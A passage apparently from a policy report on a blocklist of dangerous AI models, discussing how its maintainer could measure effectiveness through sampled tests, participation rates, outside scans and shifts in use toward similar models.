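The maintainer should report these results separately for each type of machine, since a good average could hide poor results on private servers. It can test a random sample instead of every machine. If all 300 machines in a sample block the test model, the failure rate is probably below 1 per cent, by the 3/n rule.

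But this result would apply only to machines that take part. If 30 per cent of private servers participate and 95 per cent of those have the current list, the list protects at most 28.5 per cent of all private servers. Scans like Rapid7's could provide an outside check by counting how many open servers still have a listed model a month later, although open servers may not be typical of private ones.

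The number of blocked loads is a poor measure of success. A low count is as hard to interpret as Invoke's zero, and a high one could come from a single faulty program that keeps retrying. For each real listing, the maintainer should also ask commercial hosts how much the use of similar models changed in the following month. If use of the listed model falls by a million requests a day and use of an equally dangerous one rises by 900,000, the listing has probably prevented little harm.
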